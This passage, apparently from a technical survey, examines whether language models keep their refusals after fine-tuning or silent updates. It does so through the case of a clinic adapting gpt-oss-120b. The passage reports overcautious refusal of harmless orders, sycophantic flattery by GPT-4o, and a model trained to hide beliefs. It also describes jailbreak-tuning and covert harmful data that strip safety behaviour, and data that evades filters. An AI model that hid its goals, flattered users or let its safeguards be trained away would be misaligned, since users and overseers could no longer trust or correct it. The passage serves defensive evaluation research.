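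In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. Llama Guard is a model that filters out examples with openly harmful text.

| Protection | Openly harmful examples | Covert examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98 | 75 |
| Llama Guard filter | 7 | 53 |
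| Safety examples mixed in | 93 | 8 |
| GradShield | 1 | 1 |

GradShield did not make the summaries noticeably worse. When harmful examples made up 90% of the data, it was less effective, and two rounds of filtering still left a rate of 25%. Hu and colleagues assume that the safety test is accurate and exclude attacks designed to pass it, so their results cover careless customers and some hostile ones.

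The clinic's notes may contain no unusually harmful examples to remove. Guo and colleagues found that even the general examples that least resembled harmful ones could destroy most of a model's refusals. GradShield calculates its scores from the original weights, so it can also miss an example whose gradient turns harmful later in training, as the curvature account predicts. S relies on stock openings, so it might work poorly on a model trained with NEST, whose refusals start in many different ways.

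### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng and colleagues combine two constraints during fine-tuning. One keeps the features that are active when the model refuses close to their original strengths. The researchers find these features with a sparse autoencoder, run some harmful requests through the model at every training step, and add a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + λ · (average of ‖z − z₀‖²).

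Here z₀ holds the original strengths of the features on those requests and z the current ones.

The other constraint applies to the last matrix in a layer's feed-forward block. It removes the part of each weight update that would change the matrix's output on a sample of harmful requests. This is AlphaEdit's null-space method with harmful requests in place of the protected facts. It has the same weakness, because the output may still change on harmful requests unlike those in the sample.

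Peng and colleagues argue that neither constraint is enough alone. To a first approximation, a layer's output changes by an amount proportional to

W₀Δh + ΔW h₀,

where Δh is the change in the layer's input and ΔW the change in its weights. Limiting only ΔW leaves Δh free, and limiting only Δh leaves ΔW free. For a whole network the argument is weaker than it looks, because the activations for a fixed prompt can change only if some weights change. If the weight constraint were exact and covered every matrix, the activations on the sampled prompts could not move at all. A second constraint is useful because the first is approximate and covers only some of the weights. In their experiments, each constraint worked alone and the two together worked best.

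One of the test tasks, PubMedQA, consists of medical questions and so is fairly close to the clinic's work.

| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, both constraints | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, both constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.8% | 7.2% | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1% | 8.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 15.4% | 64.5% | 90.7% |
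| Gemma-2-9B | 49.0% | 12.6% | 93.5% | 95.2% |

These are some of the best results for accidental loss, and the constraints did not reduce accuracy. The Mistral comparison is doubtful, though, because restricting the training should not normally raise accuracy by 26 points, so the ordinary run had probably gone wrong. In a separate test, the rate of harmful answers with both constraints rose from 35% to 68% as the learning rate increased.

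The method also gave some protection against harmful data. When half the examples were harmful, Llama-2-7B's rate was 30.8% with the constraints and 82.0% without. Most of the extra work comes before fine-tuning, because someone has to train the autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, most of them from harmful requests that the model refuses. The researchers tested mainly direct harmful requests and left jailbreaks to later work.

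### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Repair methods can be used by someone who has no control over the fine-tuning. Examples include the merging experiments described earlier, among them the patch for Seth and colleagues' clinical model, which worked better in some cases than in others.

Projection is an alternative to merging. Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the safety-trained model with its base version and keeps the part of the fine-tuning change that lies in the directions where the two differ. In simplified form,

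W' = W + UUᵀΔ,

where the columns of U are those directions. If the only direction is (1, 0), a change of (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0.3, 0). The calculation needs no further training, but it can also discard changes that the new task needs.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, Safe LoRA did not help against openly harmful examples: the rate was 99% with it and 98% with no protection. On covert examples it lowered the average rate from 75% to 62%, but results varied so much between runs that the drop could be chance. Projection might fail because, as Ponkshe and colleagues found, the directions that separate a safety-trained model from its base version do not seem specific to safety.

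Another repair method, Antidote, deletes the weights it identifies as harmful. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, it reduced harmful answers from about 97% to between 59% and 64%. The Safe LoRA and Antidote comparisons both come from teams promoting a different method, who may not have tuned these two as carefully as their own. Even a perfect repair would help only when the loss is accidental or when a company repairs its customers' models, because an attacker has no reason to use it.

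### Independent tests of durability

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that small choices in the evaluation, such as the random seed or the details of the training setup, could make such a safeguard look much more durable than it was. A safeguard that survives one fine-tuning run may therefore fail in the next, so researchers who claim resistance should state which kinds of training they tried.

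*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for these methods. It cites a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often reported safeguards withstanding thousands of steps of harmful training, while the most that outside testers had confirmed was several hundred.

The benchmark covers 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Each model is modified in nine ways: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six fine-tuning attacks, and one attack that interferes with activations. For each model and modification, the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, some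 models had high harmfulness scores but had lost most of their ability, which made them of little use to an attacker.

They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully an answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. Every model reached at least 0.74 under some attack. Jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84, but ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data was almost as effective, at 0.82 when it updated all weights and 0.81 when it used LoRA. In a smaller test of larger models, they were no safer, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

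The table compares two of the defended models with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CRL trains a model to separate its internal representations of harmful and harmless content, and TAR simulates attacks during safety training.

| Measure | No defence | CRL | TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.26 | – |
| Highest harmfulness after a deliberate attack | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
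| MMLU-Pro score before any modification | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | about 0.18 |

CRL reduced accidental loss of behaviour but gave almost no protection against a deliberate attack. TAR gave some protection against attacks but cut the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, which would be a serious fault in software like the clinic's.

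Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. They then tuned two of the defences against a weaker attack that used less training and little harmful data. One of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Every tuned version still scored at least 0.82 after the full-strength attack, so testing only the weaker attack could have made the defence look highly effective.

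The figures for harmless fine-tuning also come from the worst of 40 combinations of settings, so they probably overstate what a user with ordinary settings would see. The benchmark has no results for NEST or LoX. It mainly covers defences that a developer builds in before release, so it also lacks results for the methods the clinic could apply while fine-tuning.

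## Observations of released derivatives and updated services

Researchers can also compare each derivative that other people have published with the model it came from. This shows what happens in practice, outside the settings an experimenter would choose. But the two models usually differ in training data, method and prompt format at once, so researchers can seldom tell what caused a difference in behaviour.

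### Medical derivatives

Of the published models, medical ones are the most similar to the clinic's. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and responded with actions in JSON to 270 harmful orders, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. Seven of the medical models committed fewer violations than their counterparts. Across all 14, the average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower than the counterparts' rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451).

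Medical training changed behaviour even though the average change was near zero, because some model series improved and others got worse, and these changes largely cancelled out. MedGemma had more violations than its counterpart at 4 billion weights and fewer at 27 billion. The smaller MedGemma was also very sensitive to its prompt. When the researchers added a reminder to act responsibly, the share of harmless orders it refused rose from 7.0% to 96.3%.

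In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that safety declined after medical tuning. Their test consists of 2,345 three-message conversations in Japanese that use jailbreak strategies to try to make the model break medical ethics guidelines. Two language models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Qwen3-8B averaged 5.60, while II-Medical-8B, a derivative of it, averaged 4.50. For the 32-billion-weight pair, the average fell from 6.40 to 4.85.

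*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested clinical judgement instead of refusals. In one test, models assessed 40 cases twice, first with consistent facts and then with a patient who contradicted the findings, for example by denying drinking when liver results pointed to alcohol. Qwen3-8B abandoned 9 of its 33 initially correct judgements (27%). A version fine-tuned on medical dialogues and exam questions abandoned 14 of 28 (50%).

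That rate leaves out cases that changed from wrong to right. When the patient contradicted the findings, the fine-tuned model corrected six of its mistakes and Qwen3-8B corrected two. The fine-tuned model's total therefore fell by eight, from 28 correct cases to 20, and Qwen3-8B's fell by seven, from 33 to 26. The fine-tuned model was worse in both conditions, but the two models' net losses were much closer than their rates of 50% and 27%.

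In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) trained the derivatives instead of collecting them. After training on medical questions, Gemma-2-2B did not refuse 11.8% of HarmBench requests, up from 1.5%, and Llama-3.2-1B did not refuse 13.3%, up from 8.5%.

The first version of that paper had also reported a collapse in the Llama model after legal training, from 13.0% to 70.2%. The scoring program searched for refusals such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the fine-tuned model often produced a curly one. Correcting this fault changed the figures to 8.5% and 10.2%. The fault had inflated the original model's rate by 4.5 points and the fine-tuned model's by 60, so it did not cancel out when the two rates were compared.

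### Whether the medical studies really disagree

The studies measured different things. A model could refuse a single order to a robot and still give in over three messages, and neither test measures how it handles a contradictory patient. But differences in task and scoring can't fully explain the mixed results, because the 14 robot pairs all faced the same orders and the same judge, and some improved while others got worse. The choice of original model can't fully explain them either, because UltraMedical and OpenBioLLM both have versions built on Llama 3, and UltraMedical's violations fell while OpenBioLLM's rose. The most likely remaining cause is each maker's data and training method, though nobody has isolated it.

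The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. If medical training made half of all models less safe, two randomly chosen pairs would both become less safe a quarter of the time. The two II-Medical models come from the same maker, which makes it even more likely that their safety would change in the same direction.

Liu and colleagues tested both sizes of MedGemma but not the Gemma 3 models that the robot study used as their counterparts. Testing those two models as well would take little work and would show whether the models in each pair differ in the same direction on both tests.

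### Community models

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested 12 community versions of six small models, and also fine-tuned the same six themselves with LoRA on the harmless instructions in Dolly. The table shows the share of 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse, that got an answer that an automatic classifier rated toxic.

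| Original model | Original | Researchers' Dolly version | Two community versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6.3% | 5.8% | 6.0%, 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.1% | 7.3% | 4.0%, 5.5% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 1.1% | 8.8% | 2.4%, 6.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.6% | 6.0% | 0.4%, 0.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.5% | 6.6% | 3.9%, 10.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.9% | 6.4% | 3.6%, 4.8% |

The researchers' own fine-tuning raised toxicity by 3.6 points on average. The community versions were on average 1.6 points more toxic than their originals, though four of the 12 were slightly less toxic. A maker's aim was a poor predictor of toxicity. The model with 0.8% in the Gemma-2-2B row was made to remove the original's refusals, possibly with little effect on toxicity because most of the prompts are unfinished sentences, which models seldom refuse to continue anyway. None of the 12 had safety test results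 in its Hugging Face documentation.

The audit in *Safety Direction Adapter* covers more kinds of behaviour. It used 15 public tests to compare Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B with their derivatives. The Llama group lost an average of 4.9 points of safety, but one of its eight models is the base model, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions and which is therefore not a derivative of the instruct model. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, about two thirds of which comes from a single model. The median loss is 2.0 points.

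The four Qwen derivatives were on average 0.7 points safer than the original, but their acceptance rate for harmless requests was 20.1 points lower. The most extreme was a version made for calling other programs, which was 18.5 points safer, with a 29.7-point drop in acceptance of harmless requests. An audit that counted only harmful answers would have shown this version as a large improvement.

In the same audit, the researchers checked whether examining a derivative's activations could replace the tests. They measured how closely each derivative's refusal direction matched the original model's. The closeness of the match was only weakly related to the overall loss across the tests, and two Qwen derivatives with nearly unchanged directions had lost 10 and 14 points.

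Models trained to write out their reasoning may be less safe than other models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve variants of OLMo 3, an open model family, and found higher unsafe rates in the variants other than Instruct. In a separate comparison, two small reasoning models had unsafe rates of 54% to 58%, while ordinary small models had rates of 6% to 22%. These models do not all derive from the same original, so something other than reasoning training may explain the difference. A third reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, had unsafe rates of 15% to 18%, but the researchers recorded as few as 64% of its answers, and missing answers can make a model look safer than it is.

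### Published models and laboratory results

Both audits and experiments show that changes made for harmless purposes can have harmful side effects, and that the outcome varies from model to model, but they differ in the size of the typical loss. Scores for most of the published derivatives here changed by a few points, far less than for the models that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless examples by updating all weights with aggressive settings. Their LoRA results are closer to the audit results. The tests also differ, and an average over several safety tests can hide a large change in one of them.

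Selection could account for part of the gap too. People usually check that a model works before publishing it, and training that destroys refusals often damages other abilities. Suppose that 30 of 100 fine-tuned models lose their refusals, and that their makers discard 20 of those because the models also answer ordinary questions badly. An audit of the 80 published models would find lost refusals in 10, or 12.5%, instead of 30%.

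Auditors also select which models to test. *Safety Direction Adapter* favoured well-documented models, whose makers may have been more careful than most. Selection can also exaggerate the danger, because the same audit deliberately included models made to be unsafe, and Hawkins and colleagues noticed that versions with refusals removed were among the most downloaded.

Popularity is not a reliable guide to usage either. One Chinese-language model accounted for about 65% of the monthly downloads of Hawkins and colleagues' 12 community models, while another had 16 downloads.

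The audits cover a tiny fraction of existing derivatives. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* retrieved records of 834,963 models from Hugging Face, of which 49,982 had a valid adapter configuration. Testing a random sample of those adapters would give a better estimate of how often published adapters reduce a model's refusals. It would still leave out private models like the clinic's, which nobody outside the clinic can test.

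### Updates under an unchanged name

If the clinic used a model through an online service instead of downloading one, the model's behaviour could change without the staff doing anything. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version answered 21% of sensitive questions and the June version 5%, while the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

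The second result started a dispute over whether GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the programs failed because the test ran the whole answer as code. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that this was a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. They also criticised a test of identifying prime numbers because it contained only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%.

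The critics were right about ability, but a behavioural guarantee is a claim about behaviour. Software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June because of the marks around the code, however good the code itself was, while software that already removed such marks would have kept working.

Later cases show that a service's behaviour can change through a model update or a change to its system prompt. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said that its usual tests and user trials had looked good, but that none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked this kind of flattery. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change to the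 system prompt.

In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting.

### Negative flips

An update can improve a model's average score and still break cases that used to work. Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. If a positive flip is the reverse, then

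change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / number of cases.

Suppose the clinic tests 1,000 notes and accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. The update may have fixed 50 notes and broken none, or fixed 150 and broken 100. Accuracy is the same either way, but in the second case the new version gets wrong one in eight of the notes that the old version handled correctly. Staff would then have to relearn which notes they can trust the model with.

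Echterhoff and colleagues studied this at Apple in *MUSCLE* (2024). They trained adapters for the same task, in the same way, on an old and a new version of a base model, and found negative flips across a range of tasks and models. The clinic would face this problem if it retrained its summary adapter on a successor to gpt-oss-120b. The researchers cut negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 by using an additional adapter that makes the new model more compatible with the old one.

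Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuned models can give different answers when tested twice, so some flips happen without any update. A tester should first run the old version twice and count the flips. If 3% of cases flip between those runs and 4% flip after an update, most of the flips that appear to come from the update are ordinary variation.

### Detecting a silent change

A customer who suspects a change can send the service a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers with earlier ones. Single answers are not enough, because most services choose words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers. If A is a collection from a trusted copy of the model and B a collection from the service, they calculate in effect

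difference = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B,

where each similarity is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If both collections come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. They applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. For a model with secret weights there is no trusted copy, so a customer has to save a collection of answers in advance.

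Small changes to a model are hard to detect from text alone. If a model's probability of answering "yes" to a prompt fell from 70% to 68%, a customer would need roughly 8,000 answers from each version to detect it reliably. Some services also report the probability of each token, which shows such a change much more directly. These reported probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so Chauvin and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, average them over repeated requests for a single token. Their method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

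A test can still miss a fault that affects few requests. If a fault is as rare as Anthropic's was at first, 100 independent test requests would all miss it about 45% of the time. A positive result shows only that the outputs have changed. The cause could be a harmless adjustment to the provider's hardware or a serious loss of refusals, so the customer still has to find out which behaviour is different.

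## Assessing a changed model again

The direct way to check whether a claim still holds after a change is to repeat the original test on the new version. What the results can show depends largely on the number of prompts and how the tester compares the two versions.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the clinic's fine-tuned model has no failures on 300 prompts drawn independently from one source. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. The staff can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After n prompts without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

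A perfect score does not show that the rate is unchanged. If fine-tuning had raised it from 0.1% to 0.5%, the new model would still pass all 300 prompts 22% of the time. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, the tester needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

prompts for each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call 80% power. For a rise from 1% to 2%, n is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. With 300 prompts per version, the tester would detect the same rise less than one time in five.

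These figures assume independent prompts. Suppose the 300 prompts are 50 questions in six wordings each, and results for different wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 prompts then contain about as much information as 300 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or 86, independent prompts, so a perfect score only puts the failure rate below about 3.4%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used six wordings of most questions and treated each question as a single unit in the statistics.

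### Testing both versions on the same prompts

Using the same prompts for both versions usually reduces the number needed, because both tend to fail on the harder ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing overall scores. If b of n prompts are negative flips (only the new version fails) and c are positive flips, the rise in the failure rate, (b − c)/n, has a standard error of

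√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Prompts on which both versions fail, or both succeed, add nothing to b or c.

| What the tester wants to know | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- |
| Is the failure rate below 1%? (no failures seen) | 300 |
| Did it rise from 1% to 2%? (different prompts for each version) | 2,300 per version |
| Did it rise from 1% to 2%? (same prompts, 70% of the old failures recur) | 1,250 |
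| Did it rise from 1% to 2%? (same prompts, all the old failures recur) | 780 |

If the two versions fail on unrelated prompts, sharing the prompts saves nothing.

Asking each question several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers. If two models each solve half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points when the tester doesn't pair their results by problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the error at about 4 points with pairing, and at 1 to 2 points with both pairing and averaging.

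Pairing also reveals changes that cancel out in the total. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive versions of Llama and Qwen on 2,000 questions, asking each question ten times. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Over half the questions were too easy or too hard to show a change, but accuracy reliably rose on 34% of the others and fell on 28%. Asking each question once missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions.

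The tester should also run the original model again instead of relying on its published score, since a different template or grader could explain any gap between the original and changed models' scores. Kaplan had every model answer every prompt twice and compared the two sets of answers. Because both sets came from the same model, the true difference was zero. On questions about whether a model would seek resources or influence beyond what its task needs, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

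### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A test that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one. After Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice, the model refused 78.6% of 35 HarmBench requests, down from 87.1%. The drop was not statistically significant, but comparisons on this set could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points. A developer who concluded that refusals were unchanged could easily have missed a loss of ten points.

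*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect too small to matter will be statistically significant.

In an equivalence test, the tester first chooses a margin δ, the smallest change that would matter. The tester concludes that the versions are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies between −δ and +δ. This is the same as running two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate, against a rise of at least δ and a fall of at least δ. If only a rise in failures matters, only the interval's upper limit has to be below δ. When both versions truly fail on 1% of prompts, ruling out a rise of one percentage point with 80% power takes about 1,200 prompts per version without pairing results by prompt.

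The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin wide enough to contain it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated its margins from its own data, so it treats them as limits on how large an effect could be and doesn't claim equivalence. The margin should depend on the consequences of a change that large. If the clinic's users send 200 harmful requests a year, a margin of one percentage point allows up to two more harmful answers a year.

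### Inputs and settings missing from the test

Even a large paired test covers only the inputs and settings it includes. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on answers to 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers, and tested the model with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers to the questions about resources and influence, compared with training on correct advice only. It also shows how often the model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

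| Harmful share of training data | Change, reasoning on | Change, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, on | Harmful medical answers, off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | 7% | 54% |

The model trained on 75% harmful data had a 95% interval of −3.2 to +1.4 points with reasoning on. It would have passed an equivalence test with a five-point margin, but the same weights behaved much worse with reasoning off. The gap may be a different size in gpt-oss-120b, because the clinic's notes are not deliberately harmful and Kaplan tested only two small models. But gpt-oss-120b also has adjustable reasoning, so staff who turn reasoning down to save time would need to test the model at the lower setting.

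Behaviour far from the training task needs its own tests. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score for seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them changed clearly. But testing more behaviours separately produces more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so a tester should check any surprising result on new prompts.

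Random sampling is a poor way to find failures on rare inputs. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a cue that triggers bad behaviour, a test of 2,300 prompts will miss it about 98% of the time. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) similarly points out that an evaluator who does not know a planted trigger never sees the behaviour it causes.

Settings multiply the number of configurations to test, just as combinations of adapters do. Three reasoning levels, two prompt templates, two levels of numerical precision and one optional adapter make 24 configurations. Testing each with 2,300 prompts would take 55,200 prompts in total. The clinic would do better to choose one configuration and prevent its software from using any other.

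### Comparing the internals of two versions

Model diffing, which compares the internals or output probabilities of two versions, can suggest where to look for changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used a simple form of it. The researchers ran random web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into words and also used the averages to steer the fine-tuned model. The results often pointed to the training topic, even though the web text was unrelated to it.

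An AI agent given this information tried to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. It identified the broad objective for 91% of them after at most five exchanges with each model. Without the information, it identified the objective for only 39%, even with up to 50 exchanges. But the traces weakened when the training data also contained unrelated text, and broad chat training left few or none. When the data contained equal amounts of unrelated and fine-tuning text, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the topic. A model without such traces may therefore still have changed.

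Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared a model before and after a change using only the scores each version gives to every possible next token. They subtracted the old scores from the new ones at 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, then counted how often each token was among the 100 with the largest increases. They tested this on a 70-billion-weight Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, and "chocolate" was among the top tokens. The method found words related to at least a third of the beliefs. Kocher and colleagues recommend it as an early step in an audit, which seems right because it may miss most of the beliefs.

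A crosscoder gives a more detailed comparison. It is a network that describes the activations of both models with one list of features, and each feature has a direction in each model. If a feature's direction in the old model has length zero, the feature appears to be new. However, the original training method penalises the length of every direction, which can make a feature look new when it isn't.

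For example, suppose a feature has strength 1.0 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one, and training minimises the squared error plus 0.3 times the length. The best length is the true strength minus 0.15, or zero if that would be negative. The crosscoder therefore records a length of 0.85 for the new model and 0 for the old one, so the feature looks new although the old model already had it.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that this fault and a related one were common. A standard crosscoder comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B marked 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model, but most were not specific to it. Replacing the crosscoder's sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features removed most of the false positives. Even the improved crosscoder could not distinguish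 a new feature from an old one that the model had begun to use differently.

Standard crosscoders can also miss real changes. Narrow fine-tuning often affects small, rarely active features, and leaving them out adds little to the crosscoder's error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term that rewards explaining the difference between the two models' activations. In ten fine-tuned models, the method found features that changed the trained behaviour when the researchers strengthened or weakened them. It did about as well as the simpler method of averaging activation differences.

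A method that misses fewer differences between models can also report more false ones. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model. On artificial data with known differences, their method found more of the real differences but usually reported more false ones too. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a real difference is worse than investigating a false one. When they compared real models, they found a feature in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller relative of the clinic's model, that controls whether it refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

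*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends treating features that seem to belong to only one model as hypotheses to validate further. In Kaplan's experiment, Qwen's activations shifted steadily with the share of harmful training data, while its answers with reasoning on hardly changed. The shift would have been a good reason to test the model with reasoning off, but only that test could show how often the model gave harmful answers in that mode.

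Comparing activations would probably reveal training on medical summaries, which the clinic's staff already know about. They could start with the simpler method of having a language model describe how the two versions' outputs differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that this worked about as well as a method based on internal features.

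### Fine-tuning a model before its release

Developers of open-weight models can also fine-tune their own model before release to see what others could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it had to solve hacking challenges. The fine-tuned model was less capable than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

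This test measured how dangerous a hostile user could make the model, so its conclusion does not depend on whether the refusals survive. The clinic needs to know whether harmless training weakens the refusals, which the test was not designed to show. A developer could find out by fine-tuning the model on a range of ordinary datasets and publishing the refusal rate after each. TAMPERBENCH, the 2026 safeguard benchmark described earlier, includes harmless fine-tuning and could be a starting point.

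For such a test, the number of fine-tuned models matters as well as the number of prompts. If refusals survived all 20 randomly chosen fine-tunes, up to about 14% of similar fine-tunes could still destroy them, by the same calculation used when no prompts fail. The result would help users choose a model and training settings, but they would still have to test their own version.

### When the rules require a new assessment

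Regulators have to decide when an earlier assessment is still valid after a change. Under Article 3(23) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, an unplanned change to an AI system is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system, unless the system keeps learning in use and the provider specified the changes at the first assessment. The EU's 2026 Omnibus law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

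This definition depends on a change's effects, so even a small fine-tune can count as a substantial modification. The provider may have to test the system to find out whether the change affects compliance.

A different rule covers general-purpose models such as gpt-oss-120b. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines generally presume a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with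 systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

The clinic is far below even the lower limit. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, and gpt-oss-120b uses about 5.1 billion weights for each token. With 5,000 notes of 1,000 tokens and three passes through the data, the total is

6 × 5.1 billion × 15 million ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations,

about 70,000 times below the limit.

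Fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original training compute can still change behaviour greatly. Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals with five passes through 100 harmless examples. If each example had 500 tokens, the training covered 250,000 tokens. Meta's original training used about 15 trillion, so the one-third threshold was some 20 million times more compute than this fine-tune used. The threshold is therefore almost useless for predicting whether refusals survive.

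In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says that the Act balances innovation and regulation, and that not every fine-tune should count as a new model. The high compute threshold spares most people who adapt a model from a provider's duties. Compute is also easier to calculate than a change in risk, so it is a practical way to decide who has legal duties. The threshold is misleading only if people treat a modification below it as evidence that the original safety results still apply.

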